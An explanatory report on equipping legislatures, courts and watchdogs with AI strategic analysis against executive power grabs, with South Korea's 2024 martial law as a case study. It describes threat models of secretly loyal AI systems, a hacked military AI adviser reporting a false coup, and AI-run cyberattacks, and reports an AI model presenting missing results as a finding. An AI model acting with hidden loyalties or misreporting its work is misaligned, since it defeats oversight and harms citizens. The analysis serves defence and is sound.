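# Giving courts, legislatures and watchdogs their own AI strategic analysis as a check on the executive

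## What AI strategic analysis is and why its location matters

AI strategic analysis is the use of AI systems to advise on political, legal and institutional strategy, including how to spot an unlawful seizure of power before it happens and prepare for it. Governments have good reason to want such a system for their own defence. Its location matters because intelligence services and crisis units normally report to the head of government, who decides what to do about their warnings. This works tolerably well against a foreign power or mutinous officers, but it is unreliable when the head of government is the threat. A head of government who receives such a warning can bury it, dismiss the analysts who wrote it, or use the same system to find out who is likely to resist.

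For that reason, some researchers and funders want legislatures, courts and independent watchdogs to have their own AI strategic analysis. The idea is new and exists mostly as proposals. In its *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed in July 2026, Longview Philanthropy sought projects to independently monitor how governments use AI and to build tools that help legislatures and courts oversee that use. It offered grants, typically of $100,000 to $2 million a year. It also suggested that AI tools could give every judge and legislative staffer the equivalent of an expert research team.

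### The institutions and the threat

Constitutional governments divide power among institutions that can obstruct one another. The executive is the president or government of the day, along with the ministries, police, military and intelligence services under it. The legislature (Congress in the United States, a parliament in most other countries) passes laws and approves spending. Courts decide what the law means and can strike down executive acts, though usually only after someone brings a case. Oversight bodies check the executive. They include legislative committees that question ministers, public auditors, and inspectors general, who look for waste and abuse inside ministries. Legislatures also employ support agencies, which are nonpartisan expert offices such as the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates for Congress what a bill will cost.

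Legislatures can withhold money, courts can void an order and watchdogs can publish a finding, but all three have few staff. The executive has the police and most of the information.

A power grab is an attempt to take or keep power in breach of constitutional limits. It can happen suddenly or through years of small changes that each look defensible. It is called a self-coup when the leader behind it already holds office lawfully. In April 1992, for example, Peru's elected president, Alberto Fujimori, closed the country's Congress with the army's support. Self-coups are hard to detect because the early steps are usually ones the leader has the right to take. Presidents appoint police chiefs, declare emergencies and move money between funds, almost always for ordinary reasons.

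### What the work consists of

Anticipatory capability is the ability to see a power grab coming and prepare for it. Much of the work is reading new orders, appointments and budget changes as they appear and asking whether together they point to a power grab. The analyst then works out which routes to unlawful power are open, whose signature or money each one needs, and what an outsider would see first. This includes searching emergency laws and election rules for loopholes, as a lawyer for the plotters would. The rest of the work is preparing responses in advance, since a legislature that starts drafting its motion on the night of the decree will probably finish too late.

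Suppose a president declares an emergency over riots in two provinces ten weeks before an election. In the same month, the president names an acting head of the national police and moves money into a fund that the interior ministry controls. A legislative committee asks its AI system how the executive could delay the election, what the first sign of each method would be, and what the committee could do to counter each one and by what date.

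A useful answer would be specific enough to act on. It might point out that the emergency law lets the president ban public gatherings for thirty days and does not mention polling stations, which leaves room for an order closing them. Such an order would need the signature of the election commission's chair, whose term ends in five weeks, so the committee should watch for an early replacement. The answer would give a probability for each route, with reasons. It would also give the innocent explanation (the riots are real, and the old police chief was about to retire anyway), which will usually be right. It would then set out countermoves, such as a vote to end the emergency, which takes three days' notice with the recess two weeks away, or a court ruling now on the polling-station gap, if a candidate brings the case. Finally, it would list what the committee cannot learn from public documents,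 such as what the ministry has told the police.

A president could use the same answer as a plan. This raises a concern about exclusive access, where one small group can use AI capabilities that its rivals and overseers cannot. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) lists searching for legal weak points in constitutional safeguards among the things such a group could do with that access.

### What current systems can do

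AI systems have matched the best human forecasters or come very close. They are usually compared with superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting political and economic events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's ongoing test. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current news and pools the forecasts of several models. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction platforms, which often concern one-off events.

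*Not So Fast*, a reply to this result from Good Judgment, a firm that sells human forecasts, objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024 while the machines keep improving. The institute concedes that its comparison grows less reliable with time, and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Live contests don't rely on old human scores, and their results are similar, perhaps slightly more favorable to people. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a spring 2026 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, with about fifty questions on topics such as the Nepali elections, in which humans took the first two places and a bot came third. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a survey of eleven analyses, reports that the site's professional forecasters are still ahead of individual bots.

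Whether AI or human superforecasters are slightly more accurate matters little to a legislature, because it has no superforecasters on call today. Price matters more. The sample forecast that Astral Codex Ten commissioned took five minutes and cost $8, while a human panel would have taken weeks and charged tens of thousands of dollars. At that price, a committee could run the same 200 questions every Monday for $1,600 a week and review only the answers that had changed.

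It is less clear that skill in these contests carries over to the question about the election. Astral Codex Ten notes that there is little track record for long-range, society-wide or very strange events. Self-coups in established democracies are rare, so there are few past cases to check a forecast against. A system could put the chance at 2 percent for years without anybody finding out whether that was right.

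The closest test so far points the same way. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested models on the opening of the 2026 Middle East war, which began after their training data ended. At each of eleven moments between 27 February and 6 March, the researchers gave the models only the news published up to then and asked about what would follow, with 42 questions whose answers could later be checked. The models often reasoned well about strategy, looking past rhetoric to incentives, deterrence and material limits. They were most reliable on economics and logistics and less consistent on political signalling, unstable leadership and situations with many actors. A self-coup consists almost entirely of those last three, so the models were weaker on the subjects where an overseer would most need them to be strong. The test covers eight days of one war, and newer models have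 come out since, so the size of this weakness may have changed.

Strategic analysis involves more than forecasting. An analyst must also frame the question, gather the material and decide which findings matter, and AI models are still uneven at such open-ended work. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own office and marks the results as it would mark an employee's. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reported that the two best models met 65 percent of the marking criteria on average, and that Epoch would have sent back or discarded the work on every task. The models did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that call for judgment. They could suggest promising directions for research but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra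 at real work?* (Hong 2026) reported on newer models and found that none of six reached the employee standard.

In the October round, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. The political equivalent would be a system that fails to download a month of decrees and reports that the president has stopped issuing them. Such mistakes are hard to catch. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, rates the newest models as almost equal to human experts at most computer-based intellectual work, and adds that their remaining gaps are no longer simple errors, which makes them harder to describe.

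For now, AI systems should probably do the reading, compare statutes and make routine forecasts, while people choose among scenarios and responses.

### The executive's head start

Congress has its own AI tools, but the scale of the executive's adoption is easier to document. US federal agencies must list their uses of AI every year, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's office, combines the lists. The 2025 inventory contains 3,611 uses, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Agencies marked 445 of them as high-impact, meaning that the AI output is the principal basis for a consequential decision. The Department of Veterans Affairs has 215 of these high-impact uses.

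GovExec reports that the number of disclosed federal AI uses rose by 105 percent in a year, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the rise at 69 percent. The figures differ because they start from different totals for 2024. Some of the rise comes from changes in what is counted. NASA's count went from 18 to 425 mainly because it began to include research projects, the agency told FedScoop for *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Brookings also found that nearly 60 percent of the uses with a known status were still at the pilot stage or earlier, and that more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the risk information that OMB requires.

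Most of the entries, such as summaries of patients' records and a voice bot for a call centre, have nothing to do with strategy. A few come closer to political control. FedScoop describes two tools at a health department agency that flag grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's orders against diversity programmes. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, has suggested that AI could help keep the agencies' work in line with "presidential direction and presidential intent". Any government may want such tools to make sure its staff follow policy, but a leader planning a self-coup would also want them, to learn which offices were not complying.

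The inventory omits the AI uses that bear most directly on a power grab. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not report, and other agencies may leave out their national security uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) excuses the military and the intelligence agencies even from certifying that they use AI in ordinary commercial software. The inventory is good evidence that the executive has AI contracts, trained users and a habit of using AI, but it doesn't show whether anyone in the executive uses AI for political strategy.

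Overseers were at a disadvantage long before AI. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, traces the problem to the railway era, when the United States began to hand complicated questions to expert agencies whose work judges and legislators could not easily follow. Caputo quotes Justice John Paul Stevens on *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court case about pollution rules: "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Caputo thinks AI might narrow that gap by letting courts and Congress query very large records at much lower cost. That would help them review decisions the executive has already made, but anticipating its next decision would require more than that.

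### Five requirements

An oversight body needs five things to use AI strategic analysis against the executive it oversees: models, information, people, authority to act, and protection from retaliation. If it lacks one, it may get very little from the other four.

It matters whether an oversight body can use a frontier model, one of the most capable available at the time, on terms that the executive cannot cancel. An open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run on their own computers, is a possible fallback because nobody can switch it off remotely. The choice of model also matters. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found that many frontier models make highly correlated predictions, so a second opinion from a similar model adds little. The best combinations mixed accurate models that made different mistakes. If a committee, a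 court and an auditor all buy the system that the ministry uses, they risk a shared failure, in which several bodies make the same error because they rely on the same model, supplier or data.

Getting information is harder than getting models, because no amount of computing will recover an order that nobody outside the ministry has seen. Orders and budgets are mostly public, but instructions to the police or the intelligence services mostly are not, and a legislature needs staff cleared to see classified information to read them. It also needs skilled people who can frame a question and notice when a month of decrees is missing. Such people are scarce even in the executive. Brookings counted only 160 federal advertisements since the start of 2025 for full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise.

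Authority to act means the power to act on a warning, such as by calling a vote, stopping a payment, compelling a witness or going to court. In the invented country, a committee that cannot bring its motion before the recess can only publicize its forecast, however good the forecast is.

Protection from retaliation matters because the executive may be able to dismiss the analysts, withdraw their clearances, cut their budget or pressure their supplier. Much of this depends on which branch employs them. As Caputo recounts, the US Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* ended a ninety-year arrangement under which Congress could shield expert agencies from removals by the president. An American warning office inside the executive would now probably be open to such removals, even if the law creating it prohibited them.

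## The argument for sharing AI strategy capability beyond the executive

The fullest case for giving other institutions their own AI strategic analysis comes from Forethought's April 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, written by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. Most of the report explains how a small group could use AI to seize power, and the proposal to share strategy tools takes up a few pages near the end. The three were writing about AI systems that surpass the best human experts at things like weapons design, hacking and political strategy. They thought the systems of 2025 were too limited to help much with a coup, but they wanted safeguards in place early because stronger ones might arrive quickly.

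### How exclusive access could help a leader

A president who wants to stay in office unlawfully needs officers, civil servants and lawyers to cooperate, and some of them will refuse. Forethought describes three ways AI could weaken that restraint. AI systems that replace soldiers or officials could be openly loyal to one person, or secretly loyal to someone, such as the head of the company that built them. The third way is that a few people could have exclusive access to the best systems. Sharing strategy tools is a remedy for exclusive access.

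Exclusive access could arise without anyone planning it. Training a leading model costs more every year, so fewer companies can afford to. Those companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. A lead of a few months may matter a great deal once AI systems do all AI research themselves. Davidson gives a 40 percent chance that, in the first four months after that point, better software alone would bring as much progress as three years at recent rates. To keep the strongest systems from terrorists and rival states, governments may then restrict access to them or merge the companies' work into one national project. A head of state could use the same security argument to demand a version without the usual restrictions, and the developer's employees would find it hard to refuse.

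In AXRP's August 2025 podcast interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes a self-coup as a long contest in which the leader tries to remove checks, the institutions resist, and the advantage can change hands several times, as it did in Venezuela. Having much better AI strategic advice than the other side would help the leader throughout, for example in deciding which alliance to make first, which court to leave alone for now, and which steps still have an innocent explanation. Forethought adds that AI could help with targeted disinformation and with winning elections by large margins. It also raises the possibility that a leader would have no thought of a coup until an unrestricted AI adviser pointed out that seizing power was the best way to get what the leader wanted, and supplied a cover story.

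One of the report's scenarios combines these steps. A head of state puts all advanced AI development under a new agency, citing national security, and keeps personal access to it. The governing party starts to win landslides. The leader's AI systems watch the population and pick opponents to sue. They then carry out a cyberattack that investigators blame on a foreign power. The leader uses the attack to justify emergency powers and eventually dissolves the legislature. Strategic advice matters most early in this scenario, while the leader still has opponents who could win. The later steps rely more on hacking and surveillance.

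Davidson told AXRP that exclusive access is a much less certain route to a coup than loyal AI systems in the army and the ministries. A leader with a brilliant AI adviser would probably use it first to work out how to get such systems installed. A leader could also get them installed without special advice, by insisting that military robots obey the commander-in-chief. Davidson expected AI to become good at strategic planning later than at coding or mathematics, because there is no quick, automatic way to tell whether a political plan worked. Forethought is also unsure how large an advantage AI will have in politics, where extra workers seem to add less than they do in technical research.

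The case for sharing rests on the possibility that better advice might change the outcome of a close contest between a president and the institutions around the president. That seems enough to justify inexpensive precautions, though it is less clear that it justifies expensive ones.

### Who would get the tools

Forethought recommends rules on how people may use AI, technical measures to enforce those rules, and steps to give more people the means to stop a coup. It proposes four such steps. AI developers should disclose what their systems can do and who is using them. More people should have a say in decisions about AI. Several institutions should have access to the strongest capabilities. Governments should avoid a single national AI project, or build strong checks into it if they go ahead.

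How widely an AI capability should be shared depends on what it does. Few people should have access to military AI, and several government bodies should oversee it. Hacking tools should go first to the people who secure critical systems. Tools for AI research should go to developers' employees and outside auditors, so that nobody can build a secretly loyal system that the others cannot detect. Access should be much broader for capabilities used in politics: "general-purpose intellectual labor and strategy capabilities should be shared widely". These include forecasting, persuasion, and the work of lawyers, civil servants, campaign managers, lobbyists and think-tank researchers.

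Ideally the public would get these capabilities. If that is too dangerous, Forethought lists people who should get them anyway. The list includes the developer's board and many of its employees, auditors and regulators, members of the executive and the legislature from more than one party, trusted foreign governments, journalists, civil society groups and academics. If even they cannot have a capability, they should at least be able to see how others use it. A footnote adds that strong AI forecasters could estimate the risk of a coup and strong advisers could suggest how to lower it, which is the use that matters most here.

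The people on the list should get the same level of access as the head of state. This condition is demanding because AI models give better answers when they can use more computing power on a question. One OpenAI model's score on a mathematics competition rose from about 20 percent to about 80 percent with more computing power. Forethought warns that a group could share the model but keep exclusive access in practice by keeping the computing power to itself. A committee with an ordinary subscription has less capability than a president with a data centre, even if both use the same model.

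The list leaves out courts. It also leaves out public auditors and inspectors general, unless they count as oversight bodies in a loose sense, because the auditors it includes are the ones who inspect AI developers. Forethought does give courts a role elsewhere, as overseers of a national AI project and as a possible veto on unlawful orders to autonomous weapons. Extending the sharing rule to judges and government watchdogs therefore goes beyond the original proposal. The extension is natural, since a court that faces a president with better AI lawyers has much the same disadvantage as a committee does. But judges have a different job from legislators, and the report offers no argument about what they should do with a strategic adviser.

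A leader who wants power could try to abolish these arrangements. Forethought acknowledges this but gives several reasons for hope. A government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself, and institutions that already have access will fight to keep it. Many leaders may be opportunists who would never try a coup that looked difficult. Nobody knows yet who will be in a position to seize power, so even powerful people have reason to agree on protections now. This last reason seems the weakest, because a president in the first year of a term can reasonably expect to control the government's AI for the next three years.

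### How later work develops the idea

Hadshar has since put more weight on whether people can see what is happening. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, she discusses why checks and balances might not stop an extreme concentration of power, even though almost nobody wants one. Her main worry is that society may not understand events in time, either because technology is changing too fast or because powerful people are deliberately creating confusion. She would therefore start with measures that help against many dangers at once, such as more openness from AI companies, better data, and AI tools that help people make sense of events.

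This supports giving overseers AI tools, but just to help committees keep up, not to out-plan a president. Hadshar also says we should be very uncertain, because so few people have studied the problem. A power grab might come at the end of a long and messy process, after the institutions that today's plans are meant to protect have changed beyond recognition. If she is right, a legislature should spend less on detailed plans for one kind of plot and more on staff who can use the tools on whatever comes up.

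Davidson has looked for safeguards inside the executive. In a 2025 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, he suggests that governments will hand much of their routine work to AI systems, and that people could build those systems to preserve the balance of power by following the law and reporting suspicious requests to several officials. The systems might also be harder to intimidate than human civil servants. But when asked for warning signs of an AI-enabled coup, he includes whether AI companies share their strategy capabilities with political parties and different parts of government. He also thinks the danger could appear and be settled within a single four-year term, before voters have a chance to respond. If so, the institutions that can act between elections would need their tools in advance.

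Neither of them has settled which bodies should receive which capabilities. Davidson told AXRP that the report's recommendations were very high-level and that someone still had to work out these details. He hoped people would draft contracts between governments and AI companies that specify them.

Longview Philanthropy has offered to fund work of this kind. Its 2026 request for proposals covers twelve areas, of which the closest to this subject is oversight of government AI. Longview reasons that human bureaucracies limit what a government can do, because they are slow and because individuals can object, resign or blow the whistle. It expects checks and balances to weaken if AI agents take over the work and the other branches don't keep pace. Longview asked for new tools for legislative and judicial oversight, "including large-scale AI itself", especially to track the use of AI in defence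 and intelligence. It also asked for research and training to strengthen inspectors general and legislative oversight committees.

Two other areas are relevant. One would fund independent analysts who use public sources to track developments that governments and AI companies may want to keep secret, such as pressure on a company to change its policies. The other covers research tools for judges, legislative staff and journalists, which Longview Philanthropy thinks the market may not supply on its own. A separate track paid for individuals to retrain or move into the field.

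Longview's grants suited a prototype better than a permanent office, because it wanted useful results within months and its first grants would typically run for six to eighteen months, with larger renewals possible. A legislature that relied on a private foundation's money to oversee the president would also give the president an easy line of attack. Applicants had to consider how others might misuse their work. Partisan proposals were ineligible, so an analysis unit for one opposition party probably couldn't have applied, even though Forethought wants people from several parties to have strategy tools.

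### A worked example of independent warnings

The value of having several outside bodies watch the executive depends on how independent they are. Suppose, for illustration, that a legislative committee, a public auditor and a private monitoring group each have a 40 percent chance of noticing a real plot and a 5 percent chance each year of raising a false alarm. They use different models and sources, so one body's mistake does not change the chance that the others will make it.

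If any one of the three bodies may raise the alarm, a plot escapes only when all three miss it. The chance of that is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6 percent, so together they detect 78.4 percent of plots. This rule also produces more false alarms. The chance that all three stay quiet through a year without a plot is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 85.7 percent, so the chance of a false alarm in such a year is 14.3 percent. If two bodies must agree before anyone acts, the chance of detection is 35.2 percent, which is the chance that exactly two notice the plot (28.8 percent) plus the chance that all three do (6.4 percent).

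| Arrangement | Real plots detected | False alarm in a given year |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three independent bodies may raise the alarm | 78.4% | 14.3% |
| Two of three independent bodies must agree | 35.2% | 0.7% |
| All three rely on one model with the same blind spots | 40% | 5% |

Requiring agreement cuts false alarms from about one every seven years to about one every 140, but it makes the three bodies together slightly worse at detection than any one of them alone. In the last row, all three bodies rely on one model and detect only what it detects, so they notice or miss every plot together. Detection falls back to 40 percent, and a second body's agreement adds no evidence. Real cases would lie between full independence and this shared failure. If the bodies thought independently about half of all plots and identically about the rest, the any-one rule would catch about 59 percent.

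Because plots are rare, most alarms would be false under either rule. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Davidson guessed that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States over the next thirty years is about 10 percent, or roughly 0.35 percent a year. At that rate, about one alarm in fifty would be real under the any-one rule, compared with about one in seven when two bodies must agree. A sensible legislature might use both rules, with one alarm enough for a minor, reversible step such as a request for documents or a closed hearing, and two required for an emergency session.

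Forethought describes what a shared failure could look like in an army. In its scenario, the military can choose among several AI advisers, but most personnel use the same one because it is better than the others. A group of officers with advanced hacking tools breaks into that system and makes it tell everyone at the same moment that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The officers then take the main government buildings without serious resistance.

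Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers in a coup mostly want to avoid fighting one another and so join whichever side they expect to win. The trick could therefore work, because a false report of broad support can create real support. The last row of the table assumes that the blind spots are accidental. This case is worse because the plotters choose them, so detection could fall to almost nothing, and an officer who checks the report with a colleague gets the same false answer.

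Buying from different suppliers may not be enough to prevent this. Forethought notes that separate military contractors could all build on one developer's AI and share its faults. Aitchison and colleagues found that even models from different developers tend to make similar forecasts. Still, Davidson told AXRP that two separately built systems would bring much of the benefit, since each could check the other for hidden loyalties. A committee should avoid depending on the model the ministry uses, because a planner there could test a scheme on that model and revise it until the model no longer flagged a problem. Using different models doesn't help, though, if they are all given the same falsified budget figures.

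### Objections

Wider access would also give more people the means to plan a power grab. An opposition leader or a legislative majority could ask the AI for the same loopholes a president would. Forethought replies that people can keep one another in check when they all have similar capabilities, so the danger comes from a large gap in capability between one group and the rest. It also proposes banning the use of government AI for partisan ends and having several outsiders review how people use the most sensitive tools.

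Sharing AI strategy capability is safer when the recipient has little power of its own, since a committee chair who finds a loophole still has no police. It is less safe when the president's party controls the legislature. If the majority runs the committee's system, the president's allies gain a tool that the president's opponents lack. This is a good reason to insist on access for people from several parties, as Forethought does. A ban on partisan use would also be hard to apply, because an overseer and a campaign could ask how the president could delay the election in identical words.

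Rival advisers might also bring government to a halt. Forethought says little about this, and the closest it comes is a footnote conceding that very powerful persuasion tools could be destabilising if everyone had them. Advice would not give a committee any new legal power to block policy, but it could help legislators and parties use the many powers they now leave unused because they lack the staff. Forethought makes the same point about the executive, which could enforce old laws selectively against its opponents once AI made the labour cheap. Lawsuits, information requests and procedural delays also take labour that AI could supply. Some extra obstruction therefore seems likely, including of lawful policies. Deadlines and limits on procedure would probably be a better remedy than denying the legislature advice.

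A related fear is that the branches would enter an arms race, each buying more computing power to out-think the others. The executive would win that race easily. The overseers' best hope is that political strategy has diminishing returns, so that they can get most of the benefit on a small budget. Forethought's remark about extra workers suggests this, but nobody has measured it.

Security is a more concrete worry, because every new user adds an account that a foreign spy could steal. Forethought accepts this trade-off but would share strategy tools more widely than weapons research capabilities, because strategy tools in many hands seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe and weapons research might. However, one general model can have both skills. To share only the strategic skill, a developer needs restrictions that determined users cannot get around, and Forethought judged those available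 in 2025 too easy to circumvent.

A monitored online service would help, because the committee would never hold the model's files and the supplier could watch for misuse. But the supplier could also cut the committee off, perhaps under pressure from the executive. Running an open-weight model on the committee's own computers removes that risk, but also the supplier's monitoring. An oversight body would have to weigh the risk of being cut off against the risk of misuse. It could use the supplier's service for everyday work and keep an open-weight model in reserve.

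Some critics may accept all this but object that foresight is useless to people who can't or don't want to act on it. Davidson partly agrees, telling AXRP that outsiders' AI could analyse and recommend, but that they would lack the formal authority to act within government. The will to act may also be missing. In another of Forethought's scenarios, judges let a popular president replace officials with loyal AI systems, partly because the president is pressuring them, and better forecasts would not have given them the courage to refuse.

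Forethought's answer is to spread authority along with access, for example by requiring the legislature's approval for top appointments in a national AI project. Singh's account of coups suggests another answer. If soldiers and officials are trying to guess who will win, a credible public warning can change their guess, even when it comes from a body with no power to command them. The warning would need to come before the plotters' version of events has spread. It helps more against a sudden seizure of power than a slow one, in which there may never be a single moment when everyone has to choose a side. It also depends on the body's reputation, which a false alarm every seven years would erode.

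The hardest objection to sharing this capability comes from Davidson's own account of the danger. If military robots obey only the president, the president has little need of a clever adviser, and a committee with excellent foresight could do little more than predict its own defeat. On this view, rules about whom government AI obeys matter more than who else has a good model. Rules built into the systems would also apply in every office whenever an unlawful order arrived, even if no committee was watching.

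Rules also have problems, because someone has to decide what the law requires when the branches disagree about it in a constitutional crisis. Forethought points out that AI systems trained to defer completely to a court would allow that court to stage a coup, while systems that read the law literally would encourage people to look for loopholes. On AXRP, the host asked whether very obedient systems might block changes that later generations would welcome, since American independence was illegal. Davidson agreed that a simple version of law-following AI might lock in too much.

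The executive will also buy and run most of these systems, so someone outside it has to check that the rules are in place and notice if they change. This takes technical skill, and overseers would probably need AI to do it, so the two approaches support each other. Rules are more urgent where a government is about to hand weapons or law enforcement to autonomous systems. Access probably does more against the ordinary kind of erosion, in which human officials still carry out the orders and a legislature or court still has time to respond. Access is also easier to get, because a legislature can often buy a model from its own budget without asking the executive, whereas binding rules for military AI would normally need a law that the president might veto.

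## Opposition parties: South Korea's 2024 martial law warning and public funding for analysis

An opposition party has more reason than a court or an auditor to look for signs that a leader plans to stay in power unlawfully, because the leader would probably arrest its members first. But having so much at stake also makes its warnings easy to dismiss as political tactics. In South Korea in 2024, Democratic Party politicians publicly warned that the president was preparing to declare martial law. Few people believed them, and he declared it a little over three months later.

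### A warning that few believed

Yoon Suk Yeol, a conservative, became president in 2022. By 2024 the opposition Democratic Party held 170 of the 300 seats in the National Assembly. Under martial law, a South Korean president can use troops to keep order and can restrict the press and public gatherings. The constitution allows martial law only in war or a comparable emergency, and the president must lift it if a majority of all Assembly members demands this.

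On 21 August 2024 Kim Min-seok, a member of the Democratic Party's leadership council, said he had "well-founded reasons" to believe that the government was planning martial law. On 1 September Lee Jae-myung, then the party's leader and later president, raised the suspicion when he met the ruling party's leader. Lee added that the government might arrest opposition lawmakers, which would keep them from voting martial law down.

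Their case rested mainly on appointments, according to The Korea Times' *DPK's martial law claim backfires due to lack of evidence* (2024). Yoon had just nominated Kim Yong-hyun, his head of security, as defence minister. Kim and Yeo In-hyung, the general who ran the military's counterintelligence command, had both gone to Yoon's high school. The party also pointed out that Yoon had called the opposition "anti-state forces", and that the military had considered martial law in 2017, when an earlier conservative president faced impeachment. The 2017 episode was weak evidence, because it concerned a different president and an investigation under a Democratic Party government had found no illegal plot.

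In October the press published text messages in which a ruling-party lawmaker urged the national security adviser to arrange an attack on North Korean troops. Kim Min-seok told reporters that the government was "definitely preparing to create a war situation and link it to martial law", as The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Min-seok* reports.

The presidential office called the opposition's claim "groundless and politically motivated". At his confirmation hearing, the nominee replied that earlier defence ministers and counterintelligence commanders had also come from the same school (The Korea Times, 2024). Shin Won-sik, the outgoing defence minister, questioned the party's motives. Yet in March Yoon had reportedly told Shin and two other officials over dinner that he meant to declare martial law soon, and Shin had objected.

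Most of the press also doubted the warning. Daum News' *Democratic Party fans claims Yoon is planning martial rule* (2024), an article from the Korea Herald, called the claims "unsupported" and noted that the party was also trying to build a case for impeaching Yoon. The party had made similar warnings about earlier conservative governments, according to Michigan Public (2024), so this one carried little weight. Even Kim Boo-kyum, a former prime minister from the same party, thought martial law unlikely because the Assembly could have it lifted at once. He correctly predicted that it would fail, but Yoon later tried it anyway. Kim Min-seok had by then toned down his remarks, saying that his evidence was circumstantial and that he had mainly wanted to warn the government.

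In September, he and several colleagues followed the warning with bills that would require the Assembly's consent for martial law outside wartime and let detained lawmakers take part in a vote to lift it. The Assembly had not passed the bills by December, and Yoon could have vetoed them. Still, they show that the party had found the weak point in the law, which was that a president could defeat the vote by keeping lawmakers from attending.

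### Whether the warning was right

Two years later, it is still unclear whether there was a plan to detect in August. A special counsel concluded that Yoon had begun preparing by October 2023, according to Asia News Network's *South Korean ex-president Yoon Suk Yeol began preparations for martial law*. But the court that sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment for insurrection in February 2026 found that he had planned the declaration only two days ahead. Prosecutors dispute this finding in their appeal, as Financial News' *Special Prosecutor on Insurrection* (2026) reports. The appeal court is due to rule on 26 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026).

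Another case supports the earlier date. Around October 2024, South Korea's military sent drones over Pyongyang. In June 2026 a Seoul court found that Yoon and Kim Yong-hyun had wanted to provoke North Korea and so create the conditions for martial law. Financial News' *Yoon Sentenced to 30 Years in First Trial Over 'Pyongyang Drone' Allegations* (2026) reports that the court believed Yoon had needed such a situation from September 2024. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 an appeal court cut his sentence in that case from 30 years to 23 but agreed about the purpose of the flights.

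If the insurrection court is right, Kim Min-seok correctly judged Yoon's inclinations but was wrong that a plan existed. If the special counsel is right, Kim was correct about both. The drone rulings support a view between these two, since they show that preparations were under way within weeks of his warning. Either way, the warning that "the government is drawing up a plan" was poorly worded, because nobody outside the plot could check it. "The president will declare martial law by the end of February" would have been just as alarming, and everyone would have known by March whether it was true.

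Kim Min-seok had correctly warned of martial law. Two days after the declaration, he predicted that Yoon would try again, as The Korea Times reported in *Lawmaker says he's '100 percent certain' of second martial law declaration* (2024). No second declaration followed. Two predictions are too few to judge a forecaster by, but these suggest that Kim was better at noticing danger than at estimating how likely it was.

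### The night of 3 December

Yoon announced martial law in a televised address late in the evening. The decree that followed banned political activity, including the work of the Assembly, although the constitution gives the president no power to suspend the Assembly.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27 | Yoon declares martial law |
| About 23:00 | The Assembly's Speaker, Woo Won-shik, calls all members to the chamber |
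| 00:36 | Soldiers break windows and enter the main building |
| 00:48 | The Assembly opens an emergency session |
| 01:02 | Members vote 190 to 0 to demand an end to martial law |
| 01:11 | Troops begin to withdraw |
| 04:26 | Yoon announces that he will lift martial law |

The vote came 155 minutes after the declaration and 26 minutes after soldiers entered the building. The motion needed 151 votes and got 190, so it would have failed if the police had kept out 40 more of the members who voted for it. Eighteen of the votes came from a faction of Yoon's party that opposed him, according to The Korea Times (2024), while his supporters stayed away. Without those 18, the motion would still have passed, but with only 21 votes more than it needed.

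Much of the defence was improvised. Woo, who was 67, climbed a fence to get in. Assembly staff piled boxes, tables and chairs against the doors and sprayed fire extinguishers at the soldiers, according to To Vima's *The six hours of chaos that dragged South Korea into martial law*. When members shouted at Woo to hurry, he asked them to be patient so that the vote would follow proper procedure. That was probably wise, because a procedural mistake would have given Yoon an excuse to ignore the result.

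The security forces' reluctance mattered at least as much. ABC News' *South Korea's opposition parties move to impeach president over sudden declaration* reports that soldiers and police blocked some lawmakers but used little force against them. Some troops heading to the election commission dawdled at rest stops, and others ate instant noodles in a convenience store because they thought their orders were illegal. A deputy director of the intelligence service refused to help arrest politicians. The Constitutional Court's April 2025 ruling removing Yoon from office, translated in Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025), attributes the speed of the lawmakers' vote to "public resistance and the passive execution of duties by the military and police". According to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*, the insurrection court also noted that the plan was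 not very sophisticated and that there had been efforts to limit live ammunition.

The August warning probably explains only a small part of the outcome. It didn't deter Yoon, and the bills it prompted had not become law. It may have saved time, because opposition politicians had spent the autumn talking about a vote to lift martial law and about their own arrest, so they knew where to go and why they had to hurry. With soldiers already in the building, even twenty minutes could have been decisive. But Woo belonged to no party at the time, and the eighteen government members had mostly heard their own leaders mock the warning. They still knew what to do, because the rule was in the constitution.

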